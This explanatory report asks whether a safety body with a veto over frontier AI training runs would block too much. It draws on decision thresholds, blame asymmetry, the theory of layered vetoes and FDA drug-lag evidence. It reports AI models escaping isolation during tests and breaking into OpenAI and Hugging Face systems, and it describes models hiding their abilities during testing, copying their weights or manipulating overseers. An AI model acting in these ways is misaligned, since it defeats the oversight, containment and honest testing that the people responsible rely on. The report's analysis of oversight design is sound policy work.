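# Would a safety body that can veto AI training block too much?

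## What a veto over AI training is, and the two ways it can go wrong

A veto over AI training is the power to forbid an AI developer to start a large training run, or to stop one already under way. If several governments ran a laboratory jointly, a safety body inside it could hold this power, and training runs would need its approval. The body could err by allowing a dangerous run or by blocking one that would have done more good than harm. Critics have long argued that regulators lean towards the second mistake, because the public blames them for accidents but seldom for benefits that never arrive. Most of the evidence on that claim comes from older fields, especially drug approval and nuclear power, and whether it applies to AI depends a good deal on exactly what a training veto is.

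### Training runs, and harm before release

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, computers adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. During pre-training, the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. During post-training, developers improve its performance in particular fields and add safety features, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at tasks. A frontier training run aims to produce a model at least as capable as any in existence.

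Frontier runs need very large amounts of computing power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that developers prefer to gather the chips into big clusters so that the chips can exchange data at high speed. A frontier run is therefore large, expensive, and in a known place, which makes a veto much easier to enforce than if the work were scattered across thousands of offices. The same paper warns that training on dispersed hardware has become more feasible, so enforcement may get harder.

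An AI model can do harm before it is released, whereas a car or a toy does little harm before it leaves the factory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how. Someone could steal the weights of a model that the developer uses only in-house, and the theft can't be undone. The developer's own staff could misuse the model. A sufficiently powerful model could also escape human control before its training is complete, for instance by copying its weights to outside computers or manipulating the people who oversee it. Testing on a fixed schedule may miss these dangers, because new abilities sometimes surprise even the people who built the model.

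Much of that list was conjecture when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote it, but less of it is now. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused frontier training, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that August. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in, which is the basic case for placing a veto earlier.

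### From company advice to a joint veto

A safety unit with a veto can block training, not just advise against it. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The executives who want the model therefore make the final decision below board level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

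The company did adopt one stricter rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run at once if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A stop like this is a hold, which is short and gives someone time to check something, whereas a halt is long or open-ended. The distinction matters for the rest of this report because a needless hold wastes some hours of computing time, while a needless halt can lose a year of whatever the model would have done.

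OpenAI can change its own rules, and its competitors need not copy them. Axios reported that Anthropic, a rival developer, argued that its guardrails already prevent the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause. A joint laboratory would take the decision away from any single company. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines two relevant kinds of institution. One is a partnership of governments and firms that would develop or acquire cutting-edge systems and spread access to them among countries. The other is a research project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which leading scientists would work on AI safety with large computing resources. The partnership would most clearly need a rule about who may start a frontier training run.

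No joint international laboratory is training frontier models today, and the safety body discussed here exists only as a proposal. The closest project is the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. Seven European countries and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026 with more than €1 billion for its first phase, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

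### Two designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), makes the most sweeping proposal for a joint laboratory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would outlaw all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations, chosen to suit the models of 2023. Researchers in a single, highly secure facility would start with models no more capable than existing ones, try to make them provably safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones.

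The proposal says little about the veto itself. Hausenloy and colleagues call for constant oversight of models in development, "with methods in place to abort training if there are signs of dangerous capabilities". They also write that if MAGIC could not prove its work safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or breakthroughs. They do not say who would give the order to abort, by what vote, or how anyone could contest it. These gaps are serious because MAGIC would have a monopoly. If one company among several halts a run that was in fact safe, a competitor may well produce the same benefits a few months later, but if MAGIC halted such a run, nobody else could lawfully try.

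Hastings-Woodhouse supplies much of the missing detail, though for a project controlled by the US government rather than an international one. A civilian board of technical experts would sit at the top, and an act of Congress would give it legal authority to approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new level of computing power. A joint laboratory would need a treaty or founding charter instead of that act, but it could adopt the rest of the design with little change.

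The board exercises its power at checkpoints, fixed stages of development that no model may pass without approval. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four:

- before pre-training begins;
- after pre-training, before post-training;
- before staff use the model internally, for research or other purposes;
- whenever the model is to receive access to further systems, data or computing power.

At each one, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The model goes forward only if a supermajority of the board votes for it.

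Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could order an immediate hold on a run. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. The staff member would contact a designated person, who would stop the run. That person would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run stopped would then require approval from increasingly senior people. Within the hour, the staff member might have to send a written justification to the teams that handle compliance and risk monitoring. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go within several more hours to a senior official in the executive branch and to the board, which alone could turn the hold into a halt.

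Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this right and offers a weaker version. Staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. Which version is better depends on how fast a loss of control could unfold, which nobody knows.

Either design would still need a way to enforce a refusal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, describes one possibility, in which chips would begin a large job only after every party with a vote had signed it cryptographically, so one missing signature would block it. The paper presents this as speculative and perhaps justifiable only in extreme circumstances.

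### Who has to prove what

Both designs put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. In MAGIC, work stops unless the researchers can show it is safe. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, one worried employee can stop a run, but restarting it requires a new safety case and a supermajority vote. If that meant four votes on a board of five, two doubtful members could keep a run stopped indefinitely. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works the same way on a small scale, since an alarm that nobody can explain leads to a pause.

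There are good reasons for this tilt. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may hide what they can do, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project's internal incentives to favour people who are less cautious about the risk, and expects leaders who fear a foreign rival to be tempted to accept inconclusive tests. A strict burden of proof helps counter all three problems.

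The rule also has a drawback, which Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. It stops a run whenever the team can't produce a safety case, whether because the model is dangerous or because nobody yet knows how to write a convincing case for a model that powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that full safety cases were not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025, concludes that pauses are likely, and accepts that the project would reach AGI later as a result. OpenAI has since moved some way towards the same standard. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as a goal, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

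A board's blocking threshold is the probability of harm above which it refuses a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse gives an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires reactor designs to show an expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years. The right threshold for an AI run depends on the board's mandate, the legal text that defines what it must protect and what it may weigh. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety, which leaves out forgone benefit, the good that a blocked or delayed run would have produced. MAGIC's founders would expect such benefits to be large, since they hoped its first results would be scientific and medical breakthroughs.

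### Four outcomes, two mistakes

A wrongful block means stopping or refusing a run that would have been safe enough to be worth doing. A wrongful permission means allowing a run that turns out to cause serious harm, or whose risk was too high for its benefit. "Wrongful" describes the decision, not the people who made it. A board that refuses a safe model because nobody could yet prove it safe has made a wrongful block, even though it followed its rules exactly. Allowing a run with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for a modest gain is a wrongful permission even if no catastrophe follows.

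| The body's decision | What follows | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Allows a run that is safe enough | The benefits arrive | Users, the laboratory and its member states, over months and years |
| Allows a run that is too dangerous (wrongful permission) | Serious harm, or a lucky escape | If there is harm, potentially everyone, at any time from training onwards; after a lucky escape, perhaps a few specialists |
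| Blocks a run that is safe enough (wrongful block) | Forgone benefit | The research team sees the stop at once; the people who would have gained may never learn of it |
| Blocks a run that is too dangerous | The harm does not happen | Hardly anyone can be sure, unless a similar run goes wrong elsewhere |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart. In both, observers can see only that a run did not finish, and the team that wanted it will probably say it was safe. Sometimes later events settle the question, as when the body allows the same model a year later and nothing goes wrong, or when another developer trains something similar. Under a monopoly like MAGIC's, there would be no other developer to provide that second kind of evidence.

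If the quality of the evidence stays the same, lowering the threshold for blocking a training run means fewer wrongful permissions but more wrongful blocks. Better tests can reduce both. A safety body may block many runs because the runs are dangerous or because the tests are poor, so a large number of blocks does not by itself show that the body is too cautious.

The terms "wrongful block" and "wrongful permission" are less confusing here than the statistical terms, type I and type II errors, because which mistake counts as which type depends on the default assumption. A type I error is the rejection of a default assumption that is true. If one assumes that a run is safe until there is evidence of danger, the type I error is a wrongful block. If one assumes that it is dangerous until the developer proves otherwise, as both designs do, the type I error is a wrongful permission.

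### The overcaution argument

Members of a safety body face one-sided blame: they are blamed more for wrongly allowing a training run than for wrongly blocking one, even when the two mistakes do equal harm. People can see an accident and trace it to the approval, but those who lose by a block seldom know what they have lost, so they can't complain. Even honest and competent members will respond by setting the threshold for blocking lower than they would if they were blamed equally for both mistakes. The body will then stop or refuse too many runs that were worth doing.

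## How one-sided blame lowers the blocking threshold

### The rule for an impartial body

To see how far one-sided blame moves a safety body's threshold, it helps to work out where the threshold should be. Suppose the body must decide on a single training run, which is unsafe with probability p. An unsafe run that goes ahead causes a loss of L. A safe run that goes ahead brings a benefit of B. A refused run brings neither, so a refusal is worth zero. Allowing the run is worth, on average,

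(1 − p) × B − p × L.

An impartial body, meaning one that minds each mistake in proportion to the harm it does, should refuse the run when this sum is negative. That happens when

p > B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold. If B is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1/100, and the body should refuse any run that has more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. Only the ratio of L to B matters. If L were 9 times B, the threshold would be 10%, and if L were 999 times B, it would be 0.1%.

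Doctors have had the same rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor who can do no more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment to a sick patient and H is its harm to a healthy one. Stopping a training run corresponds to treating the patient, and the forgone benefit corresponds to H. Economists have estimated the best threshold for drug trials in a similar way, as the next section describes.

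Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule works only if the probability and the stakes are independent; otherwise the decision maker counts the same thing twice. An AI safety board that rated a run as more likely to be unsafe because the consequences would be terrible, and then multiplied that probability by those consequences, would block too many runs even if nobody ever blamed it.

### A body that feels a tenth of the benefits

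Now suppose that the members of the body give full weight to an accident but only a tenth of the weight to any forgone benefit. In their private calculation B is 0.1, and the threshold becomes 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1%. The threshold would be the same if they gave full weight to benefits and ten times the weight to accidents.

Medical researchers have built this lopsidedness into the threshold too. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harms of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds them, and the threshold rises and falls in proportion to that weight. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* replaces benefits and harms with the regret of failing to give a necessary treatment and the regret of giving a harmful one. A doctor who dreads the first regret much more than the second will treat even when disease is very unlikely, much as a board that dreads accidents will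 block training even when danger is very unlikely.

The body now wrongly blocks every run with a risk between 0.1% and 1%. A run with a risk of 0.5% has an expected benefit of 0.995 and an expected loss of 0.005 × 99, or 0.495, so blocking it gives up a net benefit of 0.5 units. Blocking a safer run does more damage, giving up 0.8 units at a risk of 0.2% but only 0.1 units at 0.9%, where the expected benefit and loss are nearly equal.

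The overall harm from one-sided blame depends on how many runs carry a risk between 0.1% and 1%. An impartial board and a blame-averse one would make nearly the same decisions if almost all frontier runs carried a risk above 1%, or if almost all carried a risk below 0.1%.

### A hold needs less evidence than a refusal

A safety body can also hold a run while it checks whether the run is safe. Suppose the delay uses up 5% of the benefit and the check is always right. The hold loses 0.05 units if the run is safe and prevents a loss of 99 units if it is not. If p exceeds 0.05/(0.05 + 99), or about 0.05%, holding the run is better than letting it continue. This threshold is about a twentieth of the threshold for refusal.

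At a risk of 0.5%, letting the run continue is worth 0.5 units, refusing it is worth nothing, and holding it is worth almost 0.95. Even at 0.1%, where the blame-averse body starts to refuse runs, a hold is slightly better than continuing (0.95 against 0.90). So a risk threshold that is ten times too low for refusing a run can be right for a short hold.

One-sided blame also leads a body to order holds too readily. A body that counted only a tenth of the benefits would order a hold at a risk of about 0.005%, a tenth of the risk that would justify one. A needless hold wastes at most 0.05 units, while a needless refusal in this example can waste 0.9. But twenty such holds on one run would use up almost two-thirds of the benefit. OpenAI's 30-minute checks presumably use up far less than 5% each, so even weaker evidence would justify ordering them.

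Few checks can show for certain whether a run is safe. The table below is for a hypothetical check that catches only some unsafe runs, never flags a safe one, and reduces the benefit by 5%. The body allows any run that passes.

| Share of unsafe runs the check catches | Let the run continue if the risk is | Order a hold if the risk is | Refuse outright if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.05% | above 0.05% | (never) |
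| 50% | below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1.9% | above 1.9% |
| 10% | below 0.5% | 0.5% to 1.1% | above 1.1% |
| 5% | below 1% | (never) | above 1% |

As the check gets worse, the range in which a hold makes sense shrinks from both ends. It vanishes when the chance of catching an unsafe run is no greater than the share of the benefit lost to the hold. False alarms would shrink the range further. If the board orders a hold with no idea what it will test, the hold only delays the run.

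The three columns closely parallel a medical model. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further tests above the upper one, and test in between. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan argues that such calculations undervalue testing because they treat every result as a yes or no, when many tests give results by degree. Most evaluations of AI models give a score, so holds are probably justified over a somewhat wider range than the table suggests.

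Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) reaches a similar three-way rule for AI regulation. Under this rule, regulators should stop an innovation when the expected loss from wrongly stopping it is small enough relative to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it, permit it when that ratio is large enough, and "wait-and-monitor" in between. If the available science cannot distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones at all, the middle option disappears, as in the last row of the table. Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited length and scale supervised by a regulator, as a practical form of the middle option, but thinks they suit particular applications of large general-purpose models and not the models themselves.

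The main worry with putting a training run on hold is whether the model can be checked safely. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests. If examining a held model can cause the loss that the hold is supposed to prevent, a hold loses much of its advantage over a refusal.

### When the loss, or the refusal, is permanent

A permanent loss is usually larger, and a larger L lowers both thresholds. If L is 999, the body should refuse runs with a risk above 0.1% and, if its check is perfect, hold runs for checking when the risk is above about 0.005%.

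Permanence also determines whether anyone can learn by letting a run continue. If staff could undo nine-tenths of the damage once they noticed it, L would fall to 9.9, the refusal threshold would rise to about 9% and the hold threshold to 0.5%. It would then often be sensible to let a run continue and watch it closely. Nobody can take back stolen weights, so this option isn't available for some of the worst outcomes.

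The 1% threshold is based on refusals being permanent, but they need not be. If a refused run could go ahead a year later, with its safety settled and only a fifth of its benefit lost, the refusal would amount to a long hold, and the right threshold for it would be about 0.2%. The blame-averse body's 0.1% would then be too low by a factor of two instead of ten. Much of the disagreement about overcaution may depend on whether blocked work usually comes back.

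Some people would say that no benefit can justify any risk of a loss like human extinction. In the formula, this makes L infinite and the threshold zero, so the body would have to refuse every run, including runs that might reduce other risks of such a loss. Kaivanto attributes this stance to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, which treat some values as beyond any trade-off. The weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The threshold rule is compatible with the weak version, since a 1.5% risk is a good reason to refuse the run in the example even though the run would probably have been safe.

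### Why blame might be one-sided

The economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok are long-standing critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. Their paper *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* gives the usual account of one-sided blame, using an imaginary boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug kills Tommy, reporters interview his parents and the public blames the officials who approved it. If Tommy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never find out, and nobody blames the FDA. The only exceptions they allow are rare cases in which patients organised, above all people with AIDS.

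Klein and Tabarrok also quote Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. Miller's team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By Miller's account, a supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign: "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. The story shows fear of blame delaying an approval, but it is a single anecdote from a man who became one of the agency's best-known critics.

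This account rests partly on the psychological claim that people care more about an identifiable victim than a statistical one. Small and Loewenstein (2003) provided early evidence in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, finding that people were more generous once it was settled who the victim was, even if they learned nothing else about that person.

Later work has cast doubt on the finding. Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known donation study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), *Sympathy and callousness*, and found no effect. Majumder and colleagues also found no effect when they repeated an experiment by Kogut and Ritov (2005), *The "identified victim" effect*, in which a single identified victim had seemed to attract larger contributions. In a signed peer review, the psychologist Gilad Feldman recalls a meta-analysis of 41 effects that found a very weak average correlation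 of 0.05. When Maier and colleagues corrected those data for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

This weakens the overcaution argument less than it might seem, because the experiments measured generosity towards victims, while the argument concerns blame for officials. More importantly, Tommy's parents stay silent in the second case because they do not know about the drug. They would stay silent even if the public felt equal sympathy for known and unknown victims. The applicant can complain, however, and in the economist Clare Leaver's model of officials who avoid complaints, that pushes decisions towards approval. The section on overly permissive bodies discusses this model.

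There is better evidence that people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) ran a 1991 experiment again with 313 American participants, after registering their plan in advance. In one story, a tennis player is about to face a stronger opponent in a final and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. In some versions he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Each participant read one version. Those who read about the recommendation rated the player's conduct as more immoral and held him more responsible, with a medium-sized difference of roughly half a standard deviation on each scale. People also seem to act on this distinction. *The Omission Strategy* cites experiments in which participants could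 divert a food truck from a small group of starving people to a larger one, and tended not to.

It is doubtful that this carries over to officials, because they have a duty to act. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person who did harm and the victim. Participants judged acts and omissions more alike when the role carried more responsibility, and they seemed to judge people in responsible roles mainly by outcomes. A safety board has a highly responsible role, so the public may well hold it to account for what it failed to do.

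The effect of the bias against acting also depends on which decision looks like an act. At a checkpoint, training cannot continue until the board votes, so approval looks like an act and refusal looks like leaving things as they are. The bias would then favour blocking. Once a run is under way, the board must intervene to stop it, so the same bias would favour letting it continue.

The remaining, non-psychological cause is that wrongful blocks are hard to tell from justified ones, as already described. The political scientists Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, ran into this problem when they tried to measure mistakes in drug approval. They could estimate how often the FDA had approved bad drugs by looking for later safety warnings and for withdrawals in other countries. To estimate how often it had refused good drugs, they considered counting refused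 drugs that other countries approved and used successfully, but there were too few to analyse, because most such drugs eventually win approval in the United States. To identify drugs that every country had wrongly refused, they would have needed information that no regulator had. They therefore measured only bad approvals.

A safety body would have the same gap in its own records, because it would learn from accidents on the runs it allowed but almost nothing from the runs it blocked. Klein and Tabarrok argue similarly that wrongful drug approvals tend to correct themselves and wrongful refusals do not. Even if members began with the right threshold and nobody blamed them unfairly, they might lower it after each accident and seldom find a reason to raise it.

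### How applicants respond to a veto

The calculation so far has ignored that a research team chooses which training runs to propose, and that it will choose with the veto in mind. Carpenter and Ting formally modeled this situation, with a firm that develops a product and a regulator that can veto it.

The firm knows roughly how good its product is, but the regulator does not. The firm can run up to two experiments before it applies for approval or gives up. Each experiment succeeds or fails, and the regulator sees the result. Experiments and applications both cost money. The regulator insists on a higher standard than the firm does. Carpenter and Ting set that standard so that a stronger product needs one success to satisfy the regulator and a weaker one needs two.

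After one success, the regulator may be unable to tell which kind of product it is reviewing. If it approved every such application, all the firms with weaker products would apply, but if it refused every one, it would lose good products. Its best policy is often to refuse just enough applications at random to make bluffing unprofitable. The regulator therefore makes both kinds of mistake even though it reasons perfectly and nobody blames it unfairly. As in the simple threshold rule, a stricter standard reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals.

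A regulator can delay or deter good projects without refusing any. In Carpenter and Ting's model, when the regulator starts out pessimistic, a firm with a good product may run a second experiment instead of applying after the first success, so the product arrives late. They add that with more rounds of experiments, a firm might abandon a good product after one early failure. A research team in a joint laboratory could likewise over-test a training run it already had good reason to trust, or never propose it. A board that had refused nothing in five years might therefore be lenient, or it might have deterred every ambitious proposal.

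In the model, a regulator treats an application as a stronger sign of quality when applying is more burdensome, so it approves more applications, including more bad ones. Similarly, if a safety case takes a team six months to write, a board might reasonably see its submission as a sign of the team's confidence and examine it less sceptically than it should.

Carpenter and Ting tested part of the model on FDA approvals. One dataset covered 196 drugs, half of which later needed serious label changes, and the other covered 1,071 drugs, of which 6.1% were later withdrawn in at least one other highly developed country. For larger firms and long development times, the model predicts fewer bad approvals as a firm's experience grows, and both datasets supported this. The opposite prediction for short development times had only patchy support. These tests don't cover the model's implications for wrongful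 refusals, which matter most here.

In the model, a decision also counts as a mistake only if it fails the regulator's own standard. If one-sided blame pushed that standard too high, the regulator would count as correct many refusals that an impartial observer would call wrongful.

### Several vetoes in a row

A training run might need approval from an internal risk team, then a board, then a committee of governments. Suppose each reviewer refuses 10% of safe runs and approves 20% of unsafe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Together they would stop about 27% of safe runs (1 − 0.9³) and let through 0.8% of unsafe ones (0.2³).

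The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out the general theory of such arrangements in the 1980s. Their simplest statement of it, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), compares two ways to organise a pair of fallible reviewers. A project needs both approvals in what they call a hierarchy, but only one in a polyarchy, which is roughly how a market works. A hierarchy always rejects more good projects and accepts fewer bad ones, so the choice depends on whether projects that split the reviewers are worth doing on average. If they are, requiring both approvals is a mistake. With the reviewers described above and stakes of 1 and 99, a split vote should count as a refusal once the risk before any review exceeds about 0.6%.

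The next table extends the example to runs that have a 2% chance of being unsafe before review. The last column gives the average value of a proposed run, in the same units as before. Without review, that value would be −1.

| Approvals required | Safe runs stopped | Unsafe runs allowed | Average value per proposed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% | 0.49 |
| Two out of two | 19% | 4% | 0.71 |
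| Three out of three | 27% | 0.8% | 0.70 |
| Four out of four | 34% | 0.2% | 0.64 |
| Four out of five | 8% | 0.7% | 0.89 |

In this example, a second veto is well worth having, a third does slightly more harm than good, and a fourth clearly does harm. The board in the last row, which has five members and needs four votes to approve a run, is less likely to make either mistake than three separate vetoes, because a single mistaken member cannot stop a safe run. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that a committee should require more than a simple majority when the proposals are poor on average and its members are more likely to approve a bad one than to reject a good one. Both conditions hold here, which supports the supermajority that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. However, five people must review every run.

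When any one party can veto a training run, wrongful refusals add up quickly as the number of parties grows. Suppose ten governments each held a key to the chips, and a job needed all ten signatures to run. If each government independently refused 5% of safe runs by mistake, together they would block about 40% of them.

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers read the same test report and always reach the same verdict, the second and third change nothing. Extra reviewers could even make the outcome worse. A model that hides its abilities during tests would fool all three, while their false alarms about safe models might still be independent. Three reviewers with vetoes would then still stop 27% of safe runs but let through 20% of unsafe ones, the same share as a single reviewer. The average value of a run would fall to about 0.32, below the 0.49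 with one reviewer. Additional vetoes are worth much more if each reviewer has separate evidence, such as results from tests designed by a different team.

Reviewers also adjust to one another. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer choose how strict to be. Reviewers in a hierarchy set a looser standard than those in a polyarchy because they know that someone else will check, or has already checked, the same project. This would offset some of the extra wrongful blocks. But it may not happen on a safety body if the public would blame everyone who signed the approval, because each reviewer would then have as much reason to refuse as if there were no others.

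### What the argument assumes

The case that one-sided blame makes a safety body block too much depends on several assumptions, and some are shakier than others.

- Members of the body care about blame, and it changes their votes. The experiments described above show how people judge characters in short stories. They do not show how regulators decide.
- The body can estimate the risk of a run at least roughly. It is doubtful that anyone can yet tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk for a frontier model. A board that feared blame could talk itself into a higher estimate while keeping its official threshold at 1%, which would have the same effect and be harder to detect.
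- A refusal does no harm of its own. If a less careful rival would train a similar model instead, refusing is worth less than zero and the threshold should be higher.
- No other bias offsets this one. If the research team understated every risk tenfold, a run with a true risk of 1% would reach the board as a 0.1% risk, and a board that blocked at 0.1% would be getting the answer right by accident.
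- Blame for an accident grows in step with the harm.

That last assumption is hard to defend for the largest accidents. The threshold depends on the share of the benefit that members feel relative to the share of the loss they feel, so officials who felt a hundredth of each would still choose 1%. But an official can lose a job or a reputation only once, whether the loss is 99 units or 99,000. Suppose members feel a tenth of the benefit, as before, but never feel more than 5 units of any loss. Their threshold is then 0.1/5.1, or about 2%, which is twice the impartial level. They would allow a run with a 1.5% risk, which has an expected net loss of half a unit, so one-sided blame would no longer be enough to make them too cautious.

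## Drug approval: what delay cost and what speed cost

Economists and doctors have argued about overcaution in drug approval for more than fifty years. They have good evidence that slow approval did harm, but much weaker evidence that officials were slow because they feared blame. People on both sides often treat the two claims as one.

### How the FDA approves a drug

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* (Philipson and Sun, 2007) describes the three phases of trials that follow. Phase I tests for side effects in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers. Phase II tests for early signs that the drug works in a slightly larger group of patients. Phase III usually involves more than 1,000 patients and costs the most.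 The company then applies for approval, and the FDA can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more tests. Trials and review together take between 6.6 and 13 years.

Only about 8% of the drugs that companies propose to test on people reach the market, yet the FDA approves about 90% of those that reach a final application. Many of the drugs that never get that far fail because they don't work, but companies presumably give up on some because they doubt they can meet the FDA's standard. Carpenter and Ting modelled this kind of deterrence.

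Congress gave the FDA its veto in two steps. A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people, required companies to show that a new drug was safe. If the FDA didn't object within a fixed period, the company could start selling the drug. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress tightened the rules. Since then, companies have had to prove that a drug is safe and that it works, and the FDA has had a say in how they design their trials.

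The 1962 law also required the FDA to approve a drug before it could go on sale. Previously, a drug went on sale if the FDA did nothing. Both designs for an AI training veto described earlier follow the 1962 rule.

### The gap with Britain

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) compared the new drugs introduced in the two countries between 1962 and 1971. The number that became available only in Britain was nearly four times the number that became available only in the United States. Among drugs that both countries introduced at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The gap was widest for drugs that treat the heart, lungs and digestive system, and for diuretics and antibacterial drugs. People soon called the American delay the "drug lag".

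The best-known example is the beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. Propranolol went on sale about three years earlier in Britain than in the United States. The FDA first approved it only for fairly minor uses, chiefly certain heart rhythm disorders. It approved propranolol for angina five years later, in 1973, and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975, although American textbooks already described both uses. American trials of the newer beta-blockers stopped for a time because researchers suspected the drugs caused tumours in one strain of mouse.

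Researchers estimate the lives lost to a delay like this by multiplying the number of untreated patients by the drug's benefit and the length of the delay. In some early calculations of this kind, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a two-year delay would have cost the United States $2.5 billion if a new drug introduced in 1970 had gradually reduced deaths from heart disease by 10% over the following decade. He also estimated that a two-year delay to the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have cost $2 billion and led to 13,000 deaths.

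The weakness of such estimates is that they assume the drug's benefit is known. That assumption is reasonable for tuberculosis drugs, whose value is not in doubt, but it was much less reasonable for clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that reached Britain four years before the United States. Critics of the FDA counted those four years as a loss to American patients, provided that clofibrate really prevented heart disease. A large American trial then failed to show that it helped people who had already had a heart attack. Counting only the drugs that later proved valuable overstates the harm from delay, because the regulator was also holding up drugs like clofibrate and could not yet tell which drugs worked.

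Wardell (1974), in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, concluded that Britain had probably gained overall from having more new drugs than the United States. British patients suffered more harm from new drugs than American patients did, as one would expect. But new drugs caused only a very small part of all the harm from medicines, and some patients would otherwise have taken older drugs that also had side effects. Britain also got useful drugs sooner, or got drugs that Americans could not buy at all.

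Wardell also conceded that there were few methods or data for measuring a new drug's benefit to a whole community, so this is an informed judgement rather than a calculation. Britain also monitored drugs more closely once they were on sale, so the comparison supports easier approval combined with better monitoring more strongly than it supports easier approval alone. An AI safety body could copy that combination only for harms it could still reverse after noticing them.

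*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States was on average 1.9 years behind Britain and that the gap did not narrow between the first and second halves of the period. The delay ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

A strict regulator may delay some drugs and discourage companies from developing others at all. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that companies introduced 233 drugs based on new chemicals in the United States in the five years before the 1962 law, 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Meanwhile, companies came to spend several times as much on research.

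Peltzman asked in 1973 how much of this fall was due to the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on demand, using measures such as the number of prescriptions doctors had written. He then used the model to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. He attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law, and compared the value of the missing drugs with the benefit of keeping useless ones off the market. According to a later summary quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

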